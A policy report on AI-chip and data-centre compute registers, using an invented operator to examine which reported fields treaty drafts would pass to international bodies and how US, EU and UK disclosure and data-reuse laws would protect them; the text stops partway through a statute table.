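# Confidentiality of compute registers and the transfer of firms' data to international bodies

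## What a compute register records and who would want to see it

A compute register is a government record of AI chips, or of the data centres that house them. Officials compile it from reports that owners or operators must file. "Compute" means processing power. AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100, are processors made for training and running large AI models. Developers use thousands at a time and keep them in data centres, which provide the electricity, cooling and network connections that the chips need. A government that wants to know who could train a powerful model can therefore count physical equipment. Finland's register, a reporting rule that the US government proposed in 2024 and a disclosure law that Malaysia is planning are early steps in this direction.

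Researchers who design treaties on AI want the same information because states that agreed to limit the training of very powerful models would each need evidence that the others were complying. Chips are among the few things an outsider can check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips and their supply chain rather than searching for secret data centres, because the supply chain is narrow, hidden sites may be hard to detect, and new methods let developers spread one training run over many buildings.

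Under such a treaty, a firm's report would reach parties beyond its own government. It would contain facts that competitors would pay for and saboteurs could use.

### From the firm to the treaty body

Firms' data reaches an international body in two steps. A firm first reports to a national authority, usually a ministry or regulator with the legal power to demand the report. The report contains firm-level data, meaning data that can be tied to one company or facility. The authority checks the report and enters it in the register. The government then compiles the firms' reports into a national declaration and submits it to a treaty body, the international organization that receives and checks declarations. Two such bodies have operated for decades. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the ban on chemical weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency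 (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

Firms owe their duties to their own state, and the state answers to the treaty body. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a model treaty with commentary, cites as a precedent the way the US implemented a chemicals treaty. Congress passed an implementing act in 1998, and Department of Commerce regulations applied that treaty's duties to US firms. A government can pass on each firm's report unchanged or send only totals (aggregation). Each time the data is passed on, more people can read it, and different rules apply to them.

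It can be unclear which government should collect the report. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 775 data-centre projects outside the United States. US companies operated 18% of them, accounting for 48% of the total investment value. The host state can claim authority over a site on its territory, and the United States can claim authority over the US company that operates it. Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, each state would declare the chip clusters "within their jurisdiction", a phrase that allows both claims.

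### An invented record: Operator A

Operator A is an invented company with 70,000 AI chips at three sites, which hold 40,000, 20,000 and 10,000. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose every chip is an H100 and each needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers, networking and cooling. The sites then have power capacities of 56, 28 and 14 megawatts. Scher and colleagues put the 2025 price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, so the chips alone cost about $2.2 billion. Operator A's record lists the number and model of the chips at each site, their serial numbers, the power capacity, the exact location, the owners, the customers and the expansion plans.

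Disclosure can hurt the company in different ways. *Commercial harm* is money or market position that the company loses to someone who uses the data, such as a rival who poaches a customer or a supplier who raises its price. *Security harm* arises when someone gains the means to break in, steal, spy or sabotage, and the victims may include Operator A's customers or the state that relies on them. *Embarrassment* arises when people are displeased to learn something true that the company would rather they did not know. It can also cost the company money, but only because of how those people judge the facts.

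The entries below are inferences about what each reader could do with a field. They do not come from recorded leaks.

| Field | Who gains from seeing it | What harm could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Chips per site | Competitors, who can estimate how large a model the company or its customers can train; foreign states, which can measure national capacity; attackers | Commercial: rivals plan around its limits. Security: attackers can rank the sites by importance |
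| Chip models | Competitors and suppliers, who learn what it bought and when it must replace it; attackers, who can look up known flaws | Commercial: a weaker hand in the next purchase. Security: easier intrusion |
| Serial numbers | Attackers and foreign states, who can trace shipments or give smuggled chips a false identity | Security: tampering in transit, forged papers |
| Power capacity | Electricity suppliers and competitors; local residents; attackers | Commercial: a higher price for power. Embarrassment: anger over the load on the grid. Security: help in planning an attack on the supply |
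| Exact location | Attackers and foreign states; local residents | Security: sabotage or close surveillance. Embarrassment: protest at the gate |
| Owners | Investors and residents; foreign states looking for someone to press | Embarrassment: criticism of an unpopular backer. Security: coercion of an owner |
| Customers | Competitors, who can approach them; investors; foreign states that want to know where a ministry or an AI developer runs its systems | Commercial: lost contracts. Security: intrusion aimed at one customer |
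| Expansion plans | Competitors, landowners and suppliers; investors; residents | Commercial: rivals bid first for land and power, and sellers raise prices. Embarrassment: early opposition |

The number of chips matters most to a treaty body, but it is also commercial information, because inspectors and competitors alike can use it to estimate how long a training run would take. Developers measure the size of a run in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single steps of arithmetic. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, working at half their peak speed in a low-precision number format, would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the level above which their draft would prohibit training. On the same assumptions, Operator A's 10,000-chip site would need about 28 hours, and all three sites together would need about four hours if the links between them were fast enough.

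A reader can also calculate some fields from others. Anyone who knows that a site has 56 megawatts of power capacity and holds H100s can divide by 1.4 kilowatts per chip to get 40,000 chips, so withholding the chip count protects very little if the authority publishes the power capacity and chip model.

Some of this information becomes less sensitive over time. A plan to expand is most useful to a rival before the company has bought the land. Chip models become less sensitive as the hardware ages, and Scher and colleagues estimate that an AI chip has a working life of only a few years. But a street address stays useful to an attacker for as long as the building stands.

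Embarrassment is the difficult category, because a firm that wants to avoid it has good reason to give other grounds for secrecy. Residents near the 40,000-chip site may object to a 56-megawatt load on the local grid, and Operator A may answer that the figure is a trade secret. Operator A might be right, since an electricity supplier could use the figure in a negotiation. Whoever decides whether to keep the figure secret has to ask who would use it and for what.

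### What outsiders can already see

Much of the information about a large data centre is already public, and confidentiality rules cannot make it secret again. Planning files commonly show the address, the developer and the floor area. Applications for a grid connection or backup generators can show the power capacity, where local law makes them public. Satellite images show the building under construction, and often the substation and cooling equipment.

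An outsider can estimate the number of chips from such material, but not reliably. If the outsider learns that Operator A's largest site has 56 megawatts, guessing 1.4 kilowatts per chip gives the correct count of 40,000, while guessing a newer model that needs 2 kilowatts gives 28,000. Both estimates would be wrong if the building were half empty.

The dataset of Richardson and colleagues gives a sense of how much public sources reveal. They searched news articles, government announcements and industry reports up to the third quarter of 2024 for projects in 193 countries, and found them in 123. They could identify no operator for 53% of the projects, which held 36% of the investment value. Most projects had no public chip count, so they used the announced investment as a stand-in for computing capacity. They also warn that some states deliberately underreport, especially for supercomputers,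 and that their coverage of China has gaps. Since a project with no publicity could not enter the dataset, the true share of sites with an unknown operator may well be higher. Public data are better for the biggest machines. Richardson and colleagues point to a 2025 dataset of AI supercomputers by Pilz and colleagues that covers performance, power and ownership.

Governments know about more data centres than the public does. Scher and colleagues argue that data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents (units of computing capacity equal to one H100) are hard to hide because they are large, draw a lot of power, and in many cases have been reported in the press. They think intelligence services could probably find sites with as few as about 10,000. They say it is unclear whether sites with 1,000 could be found, and they expect detection to become quite difficult below 100. These estimates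 are based on judgement, but they suggest that a capable foreign intelligence service could already know of all three of Operator A's sites, though the smallest is close to the limit of what it could detect.

The value of confidentiality therefore depends on who the information is kept from. Hiding the address of the 40,000-chip site from a major power probably achieves little, while hiding the customer list from a competitor may achieve a great deal. Serial numbers, customers and unannounced plans have no obvious public source. Even for facts that outsiders can roughly work out, a register adds certainty, and it puts every site in a country on one list that an attacker would otherwise have to compile.

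A treaty body would care about the sites that are hardest to see. Scher and Thiergart expect a state that cheats to spread its training over many modest facilities, and they give a site with 5,000 chips as an example of one that could take part in a large run. A register limited to well-known data centres would raise few confidentiality concerns, but it would miss the most likely way to cheat.

### What treaty proposals would have governments hand over

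No treaty that obliges governments to declare AI chips is in force, and Scher and colleagues write that the political will for the agreement they propose does not yet exist. The US–China dialogue on AI deals with other matters. Before Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the dialogue was planned to cover shared testing methods and a direct channel for alerts about serious AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), and VOA (2026) reported that the channel was not yet working. The meeting came three days after Washington tightened its rules on Chinese access to advanced chips. Afterward, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an understanding that humans must take part in military decisions that use AI, but TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*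 noted that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy analyst, told VOA that whether an incident channel lasts would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

So far, only drafts set out what a declaration of chips might contain. The draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research organization, is useful because it is written out in articles. It aims to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, until people know how to do so safely. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as best guesses that need further study.

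The duty to declare has a low threshold. It applies to any "covered chip cluster", which Article II defines as a set of chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s. Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, if links faster than 25 gigabits per second join them, or if they work on tasks together. Operator A's smallest site is 625 times the threshold.

Article V then gives each government 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to submit a register of its clusters, with an update at least every 90 days. For all AI chips in the clusters the register must contain:

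- the location
- the type and quantity
- serial numbers or other unique identifiers, where these exist
- the interconnects, meaning the links between chips, which largely determine whether the chips can train a model together

Most of the technical part of Operator A's record would therefore leave the country, along with information about its interconnects, which the record does not include. The list omits power capacity, owners, customers and expansion plans, so on its face the transfer would leave out the company's most valuable commercial secrets.

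Other provisions would give the treaty body some of the information the register leaves out. Article V also requires 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips, within a country or across a border, and the treaty body must approve the move. If Operator A bought 15,000 chips for its smallest site, the treaty body would know before they arrived. Because the register is updated regularly, a reader could also compare four or five versions to see how fast each site is growing. Under Article VII, the treaty body may measure a site's power use and may ask the operator to declare what its chips are doing. The declaration need not name customers, but for a site with a single large tenant it would reveal a good deal about that tenant's business. Only the owners stay hidden, because the draft lets private owners keep their data centres and the register has no field for their names.

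The draft has different rules for the most sensitive material, the training code and data, which are worth far more to an AI developer than a list of chips. Article IV requires a report containing all of the code and data before a training run above 10²² FLOP. Staff of the treaty body may study them under supervision, at the training site or through a secure channel, and inspectors may not carry data or storage devices away. This restriction has a large gap, because the treaty body may also ask for copies of the model itself, including the final version.

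Article X requires the treaty body to take precautions to protect commercial, industrial, security and state secrets. It also requires the body to pass everything it receives or generates to the United States and China, which would run their own checks, and forbids it to filter or withhold anything from them. The stated reason is that neither power would trust a verdict it could not reach by itself. Operator A's addresses and serial numbers would therefore reach both Washington and Beijing, even if all three of its sites stood in a third country. Rivals have exchanged such facts under secrecy before. As Scher and colleagues note, the 1991 START I treaty on strategic nuclear weapons came with a classified agreement on the coordinates and site diagrams of declared arms. But those sites held the weapons of the two states making the exchange, not the property of companies in other countries.

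Other proposals would collect different information. Scher and Thiergart describe inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips and set up cameras, or alternatively chips that report their own location remotely. The remote method might reveal only a chip's general location, which would avoid much of the security harm of disclosing an exact address, but it would probably need better protection against tampering than current chips have. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a global registry of compute, custody records for each chip, and identity checks on the buyers of computing power. Their system would track users as well as hardware, so it would cover the customer list that Article V leaves out.

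These plans all include a record of chips, but this supports the idea less than it appears to because the plans are not fully independent. Al Ramiah and colleagues took most of their mechanisms from Scher and Thiergart, and Scher is also the first author of the 2025 draft.

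## When the public can obtain a firm's report under freedom-of-information law

A national authority holds Operator A's record before any of it reaches a treaty body, and in most democracies anyone can ask that authority for a copy. Freedom-of-information laws give the public a right to see government records, including reports that companies were required to file. These laws exempt confidential business information, but the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom define it differently, so the same entry could stay secret in one system and be released in another.

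### How American courts decide what is confidential

The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requires federal agencies to release records to anyone who asks, unless one of nine exemptions applies. The agency has to prove that an exemption applies, and courts read the exemptions narrowly. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and "privileged or confidential" commercial or financial information that an agency obtained from a person, which includes a company. Courts have had to define "commercial" and "confidential" because Congress did not.

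For 45 years most courts followed *National Parks and Conservation Association v. Morton*, a 1974 decision of the federal appeals court in Washington. It treated information as confidential if releasing it would probably either make it harder for the government to get such information in future or substantially harm the firm's competitive position. Firms that had to report by law usually argued competitive harm. Operator A would have needed evidence for each field that a rival could use the information against it. It could have shown this easily for the customer list, but not for a fact that was merely embarrassing.

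The Supreme Court rejected the "substantial competitive harm" test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store in the country took in food stamps every year. The trial judge found that releasing the data would not cause substantial competitive harm and ordered its disclosure. A grocers' trade association appealed and won, because the majority found that the statute's text does not require competitive harm. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. It left open whether the assurance is always necessary. Three justices would still have required genuine harm.

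Operator A would now need to prove that it habitually keeps the information private, which is much easier than proving what a rival would do. Even an embarrassing fact qualifies for protection from disclosure if it is commercial and the company keeps it private.

Congress added a separate harm requirement in 2016. An agency may withhold a record only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits release. In *Seife v. Food and Drug Administration* (2022), the federal appeals court in New York interpreted this as harm to the commercial or financial interests of the firm that filed the record. On that reading, an agency withholding Operator A's chip count would still need an explanation of how a rival could use it to harm Operator A, although the harm need not be substantial.

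The firm also has a right to object. Under a 1987 executive order, an agency considering release must generally notify the firm and give it time to respond. If the agency overrules the objection, it must explain why in writing and wait before releasing anything, so that the firm can ask a court to block the release.

### A promise of secrecy that failed

In 2018 the Center for Investigative Reporting, a non-profit news organization, began trying to obtain workforce reports that federal contractors filed with the government. Each report gave the number of employees in ten job categories, by sex and by race or ethnicity. According to a law firm's note on Mondaq, contractors had understood that the government must keep these reports confidential.

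One of the Center's requests covered reports from 2016 to 2020 by all contractors with more than one location. The Department of Labor asked the contractors whether they objected to release. It released the reports of those that did not object and, relying on Exemption 4 alone, withheld 16,755 reports from 4,141 contractors that did.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled against the department in *Center for Investigative Reporting v. United States Department of Labor*, in an opinion by Judge Johnstone (2025). The court held that information is commercial if someone made it to be bought and sold, or if it describes an exchange of goods or services for profit. It found that the reports were not commercial, so it did not need to decide whether they were confidential.

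An indirect link to profit is not enough to keep a firm's report confidential. Allied Universal, the country's largest provider of security guards, sells guard time by the hour, and the department argued that its headcount showed how many hours it could supply. Johnstone answered that the reports gave no schedules, wages or work locations, so headcount was only one of several factors that determined sales and profit. Having several years of reports did not make the link more direct.

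Operator A sells computing time much as Allied Universal sells guard time, so a requester could argue that a count of 40,000 chips at one site does not, on its own, show how many hours customers bought or what they paid. Operator A could reply that chips are goods it bought, and that the opinion lists inventories as commercial information and cites a case about the number and types of animals that a firm imported. This reply would probably succeed for chip counts and models. Power capacity is more likely to be disclosed because, like a headcount, it only limits what the company can sell.

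Under the opinion, customers' identities, supply chains and forecasts of future business are commercial, so Operator A's customer list and expansion plans seem protected from disclosure. The names of its owners and the address of a site describe no transaction, so they seem to fall outside Exemption 4. The risk of sabotage would not bring an address within that exemption, and the authority would have to use a different one, such as the exemption for classified national-security information.

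The ruling binds only federal courts in the western states, but FOIA lets requesters sue where they live or have their main office. A newsroom in California can therefore sue under the Ninth Circuit's definition, wherever the agency keeps the records. An official in Washington who promises Operator A confidentiality under Exemption 4 cannot choose which court will decide whether the exemption applies.

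The department did not seek further review. According to the note on Mondaq, it agreed with the Center to release the 2016–2020 reports on 25 February 2026. The note was published before that date, so it does not confirm the release. Firms that denied having been federal contractors were still contesting disclosure, and requests for the 2021 reports were pending. In January 2025, President Trump had revoked the executive order behind the reporting duty, but FOIA still applied to the old reports the government held.

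### Non-disclosure agreements and what firms customarily keep private

Even if a field is commercial, Operator A must show that it customarily and actually keeps that field private. Firms used to be able to easily cite non-disclosure agreements with local officials as evidence. Developers asked mayors and councillors to sign these agreements while choosing a site, so residents sometimes learned of a data centre only after the officials had negotiated tax breaks for it.

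*Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?* (Saxena, 2026) reports that three of the largest data center builders gave up nondisclosure agreements in 2026. Microsoft did so in March, after five Wisconsin communities had signed agreements tied to possible projects. Amazon followed in October, days after Democrats on the House Judiciary Committee questioned the practice, and OpenAI followed in the week of the November midterm elections.

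These pledges do not make a company's records public. A developer can tell a mayor very little even if the mayor is free to repeat it. OpenAI kept narrow protections for confidential business information, and the pledges do not always cover partners and contractors. One OpenAI project in Wisconsin still depends on two confidentiality agreements that its partners signed with a state agency. Developers still want to conceal possible tenants, financing and engineering plans, so Operator A could give up its confidentiality agreements and still plausibly claim that it keeps its customer list private.

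A company would find it harder to claim that location, power capacity and expansion plans are confidential. Once a mayor can tell residents a project's electricity demand, the company can hardly say that it keeps the figure private. Expansion plans also stop being secret as a project advances. Stacie McDonald, who helps developers communicate with residents, told Saxena's panel that construction workers tell the whole town anyway.

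Companies differ in what they publish. Of the 186 data centres of at least 500 kilowatts in the Netherlands in late 2025, 44 published their electricity use and 47 their water use, according to TechRadar's *Most data centers are still refusing to say how much water*. Under *Argus Leader*, confidentiality depends on how the owner treats the information, so a US agency with the same mix of firms might have to release one operator's power figures and withhold another's. This gives companies a reason not to publish voluntarily, because publishing a figure weakens their claim to keep later ones secret.

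### A statute that bars release

Congress can avoid these problems by making the register confidential in the law that creates it. Exemption 3 covers records that another statute specifically protects, if that statute leaves the agency no discretion, sets particular criteria for withholding, or names particular types of information to withhold. The agency then does not have to show that a chip count is commercial or that Operator A customarily keeps it private. A statute passed since late October 2009 must also cite Exemption 3, so the protection could fail if the drafters leave out the citation.

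Congress used this method for the reports that chemical firms file under the chemical weapons treaty. The US reporting rule proposed in 2024 relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which restricts publication of a firm's answers if the firm asks for confidential treatment. The President can lift that restriction on national-defence grounds.

The protection works only if the agency invokes it. In the workforce case, the note on Mondaq argues, the Labor Department could have invoked a provision of the Civil Rights Act. The department had received the reports through the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which the Act allows to share such data only on condition that the recipient does not make it public. The note suggests that the department avoided this argument because it would have had to admit that it should not have asked for the data, and that the Commission had shared the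 data without the required condition. No court ruled on this, and the note takes the employers' side. Still, it shows that Operator A's position is weak in one respect, because the company can object on every available ground but the agency decides which grounds to defend in court.

### How the EU made every site's figures confidential

The European Union has made a whole class of data-centre reports confidential in advance. Its Energy Efficiency Directive, revised in 2023, requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to publish information such as their energy and water use, except where the law protects business secrets or confidentiality. All three of Operator A's sites would be well above the threshold. The European Commission, the EU's executive, then wrote detailed rules (Delegated Regulation 2024/1364) and set up a European database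 for the figures.

The Commission can see every site's entry, and each member state can see the entries from its own territory. The public gets totals for each country and for the EU. Article 5(5), quoted in full in Landmark Chambers' *The EU Data Centre Regulation*, requires officials to "keep confidential all information and key performance indicators for individual data centres". It also classes this information as affecting operators' commercial interests, which is a ground under EU law for refusing requests.

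Industry proposed that article. Schmidt and Joyner (2026), in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, compared successive drafts. Under the Commission's December 2023 draft, the data were to appear in aggregated form. At the start of 2024, Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, proposed the same additional article, which would also block freedom-of-information requests. The final text of March 2024 included it almost word for word.

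In comments quoted by Landmark Chambers, Microsoft argued that electricity and data-traffic figures would show competitors where demand was strongest and therefore where to invest. It added that attackers could use a site's total bandwidth to work out how much traffic would overwhelm it, and that some sites hold government data at confidential locations. These are specific commercial and security harms, and Operator A could fairly claim some of them. But they concern particular fields, and the article covers everything in the database, including water use, for which Microsoft gives no reason in the quoted comments.

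AFP's *EU denies bowing to tech lobby on data centre green impact* (2026) reported that the Commission denies having copied the text. An EU official told Schmidt and Joyner that confidentiality had always been part of the proposal, and that the Commission had analysed the many comments it received and adopted a text reflecting them. The draft did include the plan to publish only totals, but not the bar on requests. Sources close to the Commission explained the confidentiality by saying that operators might stop reporting if the public could see each site's figures.

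### The objection under the Aarhus Convention

The legal challenge to Article 5(5) rests on the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public access to environmental information that the EU joined in 2005. The Convention lets an authority refuse a request on grounds of commercial confidentiality only if release would harm confidentiality that the law protects for the sake of a legitimate economic interest. The authority must interpret this ground narrowly and weigh the public interest in disclosure. It must also disclose information on emissions that is relevant to protecting the environment.

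Critics say that a rule covering every figure from every site leaves authorities no interests to weigh, and they have strong precedents. In case C-266/09, the EU's Court of Justice held that authorities must balance the interests in each individual case, and that legislation may set criteria for this but may not replace it. The Convention's Compliance Committee found against Slovakia after its nuclear regulator listed whole categories of information as secret with no possibility of release. Landmark Chambers concludes that Article 5(5) appears inconsistent with both decisions. Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the article could violate EU transparency rules. One of them, Jerzy Jendrośka, served for 19 years on the body overseeing the Convention and could not recall a comparable case.

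The Commission could defend Article 5(5) by pointing to its references to two EU access laws, both of which require officials to consider the public interest. A court could then read the article as settling only that the figures are commercially sensitive, leaving officials to weigh that sensitivity against the public interest. But under the article's first sentence, officials "shall keep confidential" the figures, which is hard to reconcile with that reading. A senior Commission official also told national authorities in early 2025 that they were obliged to keep the figures secret. Members of the European Parliament called the provision unlawful and objected to that instruction, according to Investigate Europe's *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*.

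A requester can also argue that the information concerns emissions. Under an EU regulation that applies the Convention to EU institutions, the public interest in such information overrides commercial interests, so the two need not be weighed. Charis Papaevangelou, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, relied on this rule in February 2026 when he asked the Commission for site-level energy and water figures with the operators' names removed. He cited C-673/13 P, in which the Court of Justice read "emissions" broadly but also said that a link to emissions, even a direct one, is not always enough. Information on exhaust from a backup generator clearly qualifies, but it is less certain that figures on a data centre's electricity use do, since most of the resulting emissions come from power stations elsewhere.

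Lighthouse Reports, a Dutch non-profit newsroom, took the dispute to the Compliance Committee in late September 2026, after reporters had requested the figures in all 27 member states. *Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres' energy and water use* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the committee would decide in November whether to admit the complaint. Admission would not settle whether the EU had broken the Convention, and the committee cannot strike down an EU law. A finding against the EU would create political pressure, but the EU has been slow to comply with earlier findings about access to justice and public participation, and two of five cases remain open, according to Transparency International EU's *Where transparency protects the climate*.

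Power capacity is probably environmental information too, so leaving energy statistics out of a compute register would not avoid this dispute. If the Convention requires officials to release power capacity figures, they will in effect release many of the chip counts as well.

### Two exemptions and an environmental exception in the United Kingdom

The UK's Freedom of Information Act 2000 has two main exemptions for company data. Section 41 covers information that an authority obtained from someone else, if that person or another could sue for breach of confidence over its release. A court normally considers whether the information is private in nature, whether the recipient should have understood that it was confidential, and whether release would harm the firm. A "confidential" stamp on Operator A's report would help show that the company expected confidentiality, but would not settle whether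 the exemption applies.

Section 43 covers trade secrets and any information whose release would, or would be likely to, prejudice someone's commercial interests. The risk of prejudice has to be real and significant. Operator A could argue that rivals would use its customer list to approach its customers. Its argument for withholding an expansion plan would weaken once it had bought the land and announced the project.

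Officials have to weigh the public interest under both exemptions, but an even balance favours the requester under section 43 and the company under section 41. Section 43 requires the authority to release the information unless the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. Section 41 is an "absolute" exemption, so the Act's public-interest test does not apply to it. Officials still have to consider the public interest, because a company cannot win a claim for breach of confidence if the public interest justified the disclosure.

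Requests for environmental information fall under the Environmental Information Regulations 2004 instead of the Act. The regulations presume disclosure, apply a public-interest test to the exception for commercial confidentiality, and do not let an authority use that exception for information on emissions. Operator A's energy and water figures would fall under the regulations, and its power capacity probably would too. Section 44 of the Act, like Exemption 3, exempts information that other legislation prohibits an authority from releasing. But the regulations override such prohibitions for environmental information, so Parliament would have to address the regulations expressly to keep a site's power capacity secret.

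The table applies the three systems to Operator A's record. The entries are predictions from the rules, because no court has yet applied those rules to such a record. The American column assumes that Congress has not passed a specific secrecy law, and the European column assumes that Article 5(5) stands.

| Field | United States, Exemption 4 | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips per site; chip models | Probably secret, though the workforce ruling gives requesters an argument | Outside the energy database, so officials would weigh each request | Probably secret if the figures are current and would help rivals |
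| Serial numbers | Uncertain: they identify goods but say little about trade | Officials would weigh each request; security is the better ground | Probably secret, mainly on security grounds |
| Power capacity | Uncertain, and weaker if the firm or a local official has disclosed it | Secret under Article 5(5), which the Aarhus complaint challenges | Likely to come out unless the firm shows specific harm |
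| Exact location | Little protection under Exemption 4; other exemptions may apply | Secret as a database entry, though often public elsewhere | Little protection if planning files show it |
| Owners | Little protection | Secret as a database entry, though company registers may show them | Little protection if company registers show them |
| Customers | Secret if the firm keeps them private | Probably secret | Probably secret |
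| Expansion plans | Secret until the firm reveals them | Probably secret until the firm reveals them | Probably secret until the firm reveals them |

### The case for public access

People who live near a data centre share its power grid and water supply, and they can influence the project only before officials approve it. Aggregated figures don't help them do this. The neighbours of Operator A's 56-megawatt site, for example, cannot work out from a national total how much of the local supply the site will take.

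The EU's new label, which will grade data centres from A to G starting in summer 2027, won't show how much electricity a site uses, because the grade is based largely on ratios such as energy efficiency. Operator A's 56-megawatt and 14-megawatt sites could receive the same grade even if the larger one used four times as much electricity. Lighthouse Reports' *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026) argues that the Commission already holds the actual consumption figures and has chosen to publish less informative ones.

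Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the government's numbers. The Commission's total for 2025 was 20.7 terawatt-hours of electricity, based on data that it admits are incomplete. *EU's AI Data Center Boom Threatens Climate Targets As Energy Demand Soars* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) describes a year-long journalistic project that examined about 2,900 existing and planned sites and estimated current use at 77 terawatt-hours a year. The project included 32 countries, some of them outside the EU, and estimated consumption where it had no report. Without site-level figures, nobody outside government can establish how much of the gap comes from differences in coverage, bad estimates, or operators who failed to report.

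Checks by outsiders would also be valuable for a compute register. A resident may notice that a building declared half empty is running a full set of cooling units, and a grid engineer may notice that a declared load is too small. Officials lose this help if they keep each site's entry secret, and the secrecy mainly excludes residents, researchers and small newsrooms, not foreign intelligence services.

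The history of Article 5(5) shows how far a government may go in accepting companies' claims of commercial secrecy. Fear that firms will stop reporting is a weak reason for a blanket secrecy rule. Reporting is a legal duty, and Schmidt and Joyner found that only 36% of eligible EU sites had complied even with secrecy guaranteed. Secrecy may also increase the opposition that companies fear. By November 2026, more than 100 groups were calling for a moratorium on new data centres in Europe (Jahangir, 2026, *Europe's AI Ambitions Meet the Data Center Backlash*).

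These are strong arguments for publishing the power capacity, electricity and water use, and location of large sites. They give little reason to publish serial numbers or customer names, which would help thieves and competitors far more than residents. But if a legislature wants residents to know how much electricity a site draws from the grid, it has to accept that competitors will be able to estimate how many chips the site holds.

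## What other parts of government may do with the data

An authority that keeps Operator A's report from the public can still pass it to other officials. A tax inspector could compare the 70,000 chips with the equipment on which the company claims deductions. A competition authority could use the customer list against the company in a merger case, and a ministry that wants to rent computing power could read the expansion plans before negotiating the price. Export-control officials could look for the serial numbers of smuggled chips. A use limitation is a rule that bars officials from using data collected for one purpose for another.

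Some reuse is desirable. Few people would want officials to ignore smuggled chips, and a register would do little to help police a treaty if nobody could use its data for enforcement. A legislature therefore has to decide which uses to allow and how hard it should be for a later government to add more.

### Four American statutes

The strictest of the four is the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA), which Congress first passed in 2002 and which is now in Title 44 of the U.S. Code. It applies when an agency collects data exclusively for statistics and pledges confidentiality. Staff may not disclose the data for any non-statistical use in a form that identifies the firm, unless the firm gives informed consent, the head of the agency approves, and no other law forbids it. An official who wilfully gives the data to a person or agency not entitled to it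 commits a felony.

This rules out administrative, regulatory, law-enforcement and adjudicatory uses, which the definitions on govinfo, the US government's publishing site, class as non-statistical. Data also counts as identifying a firm if a reader could reasonably infer the firm's identity indirectly. Deleting Operator A's name would therefore not be enough if everyone in the industry knew who ran the only 56-megawatt site in the region.

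Under two notable exceptions in the U.S. Code, Congress can obtain the data for statistical purposes, including oversight of an agency's statistical work, and an agency can send false answers to prosecutors. The statisticians could therefore tell prosecutors if Operator A lied about smuggled chips, but they could not tell the export-control office if it listed them truthfully.

This protection could soon matter for data centres. In March, the federal Energy Information Administration (EIA 2026) launched voluntary pilot surveys of 196 companies that operate data centres in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC. The questions cover electricity consumption, site characteristics and servers. Senator Warren's office (2026) published a letter in which the agency said it planned a mandatory survey after the pilots.

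CIPSEA would protect the answers only if EIA pledged confidentiality and designated them for exclusively statistical use. It would then override several energy statutes that could otherwise give other officials access. On forms outside CIPSEA, EIA warns companies that it must give their data to other federal agencies that request it for official use, and that those agencies may use it for regulation or law enforcement. Operator A could therefore face very different risks from two surveys with the same questions, depending on whether CIPSEA covers them.

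The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 protects security information that companies volunteer to the Department of Homeland Security, such as an account of how an attacker could cut the power to a site. Federal, state and local officials may see this "protected critical infrastructure information" if their work on infrastructure security requires it. They may not use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's written consent. The department's regulations also forbid other regulatory uses unless both the company and the programme's manager agree in writing. But officials may use the information to investigate or prosecute crimes, and Congress and its audit office may obtain it.

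This Act would not protect the data in a compulsory register, because it covers only information that the department obtained without using its legal powers. Operator A could protect a voluntary report on weaknesses in its cooling system, but not the chip count that the law required it to file. The government may also collect the same facts by another route and use them as other laws allow.

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the President demand information from companies for national defence. Section 705(d) prohibits disclosure of an answer if the company requests confidentiality or the President considers the answer confidential. The President can lift this protection without the company's consent. The subsection does not list prohibited uses of the data or specify whether passing a report to another department counts as disclosure.

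The Trade Secrets Act, despite its name, covers most sensitive business information that federal employees learn at work, including details of a company's operations and sources of income. It makes unauthorized disclosure a crime, but it does not restrict how an official who lawfully holds the information may use it. It also permits any disclosure "authorized by law".

In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the carmaker sued to stop the government from releasing its affirmative-action reports. The Supreme Court held that a regulation can authorize disclosures the Trade Secrets Act would otherwise forbid, if the regulation rests on a grant of power from Congress. It also held that the Act itself gives companies no right to sue. Only federal prosecutors can therefore enforce its criminal penalty, and they would have to charge a fellow official.

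| Statute | Who may see the data | Which uses it bars | Who can lift the bar | Maximum penalty for an official |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIPSEA | The collecting agency's staff and its designated agents | Everything except statistics, apart from prosecuting false answers | The company and the agency head together | 5 years in prison, a $250,000 fine, or both |
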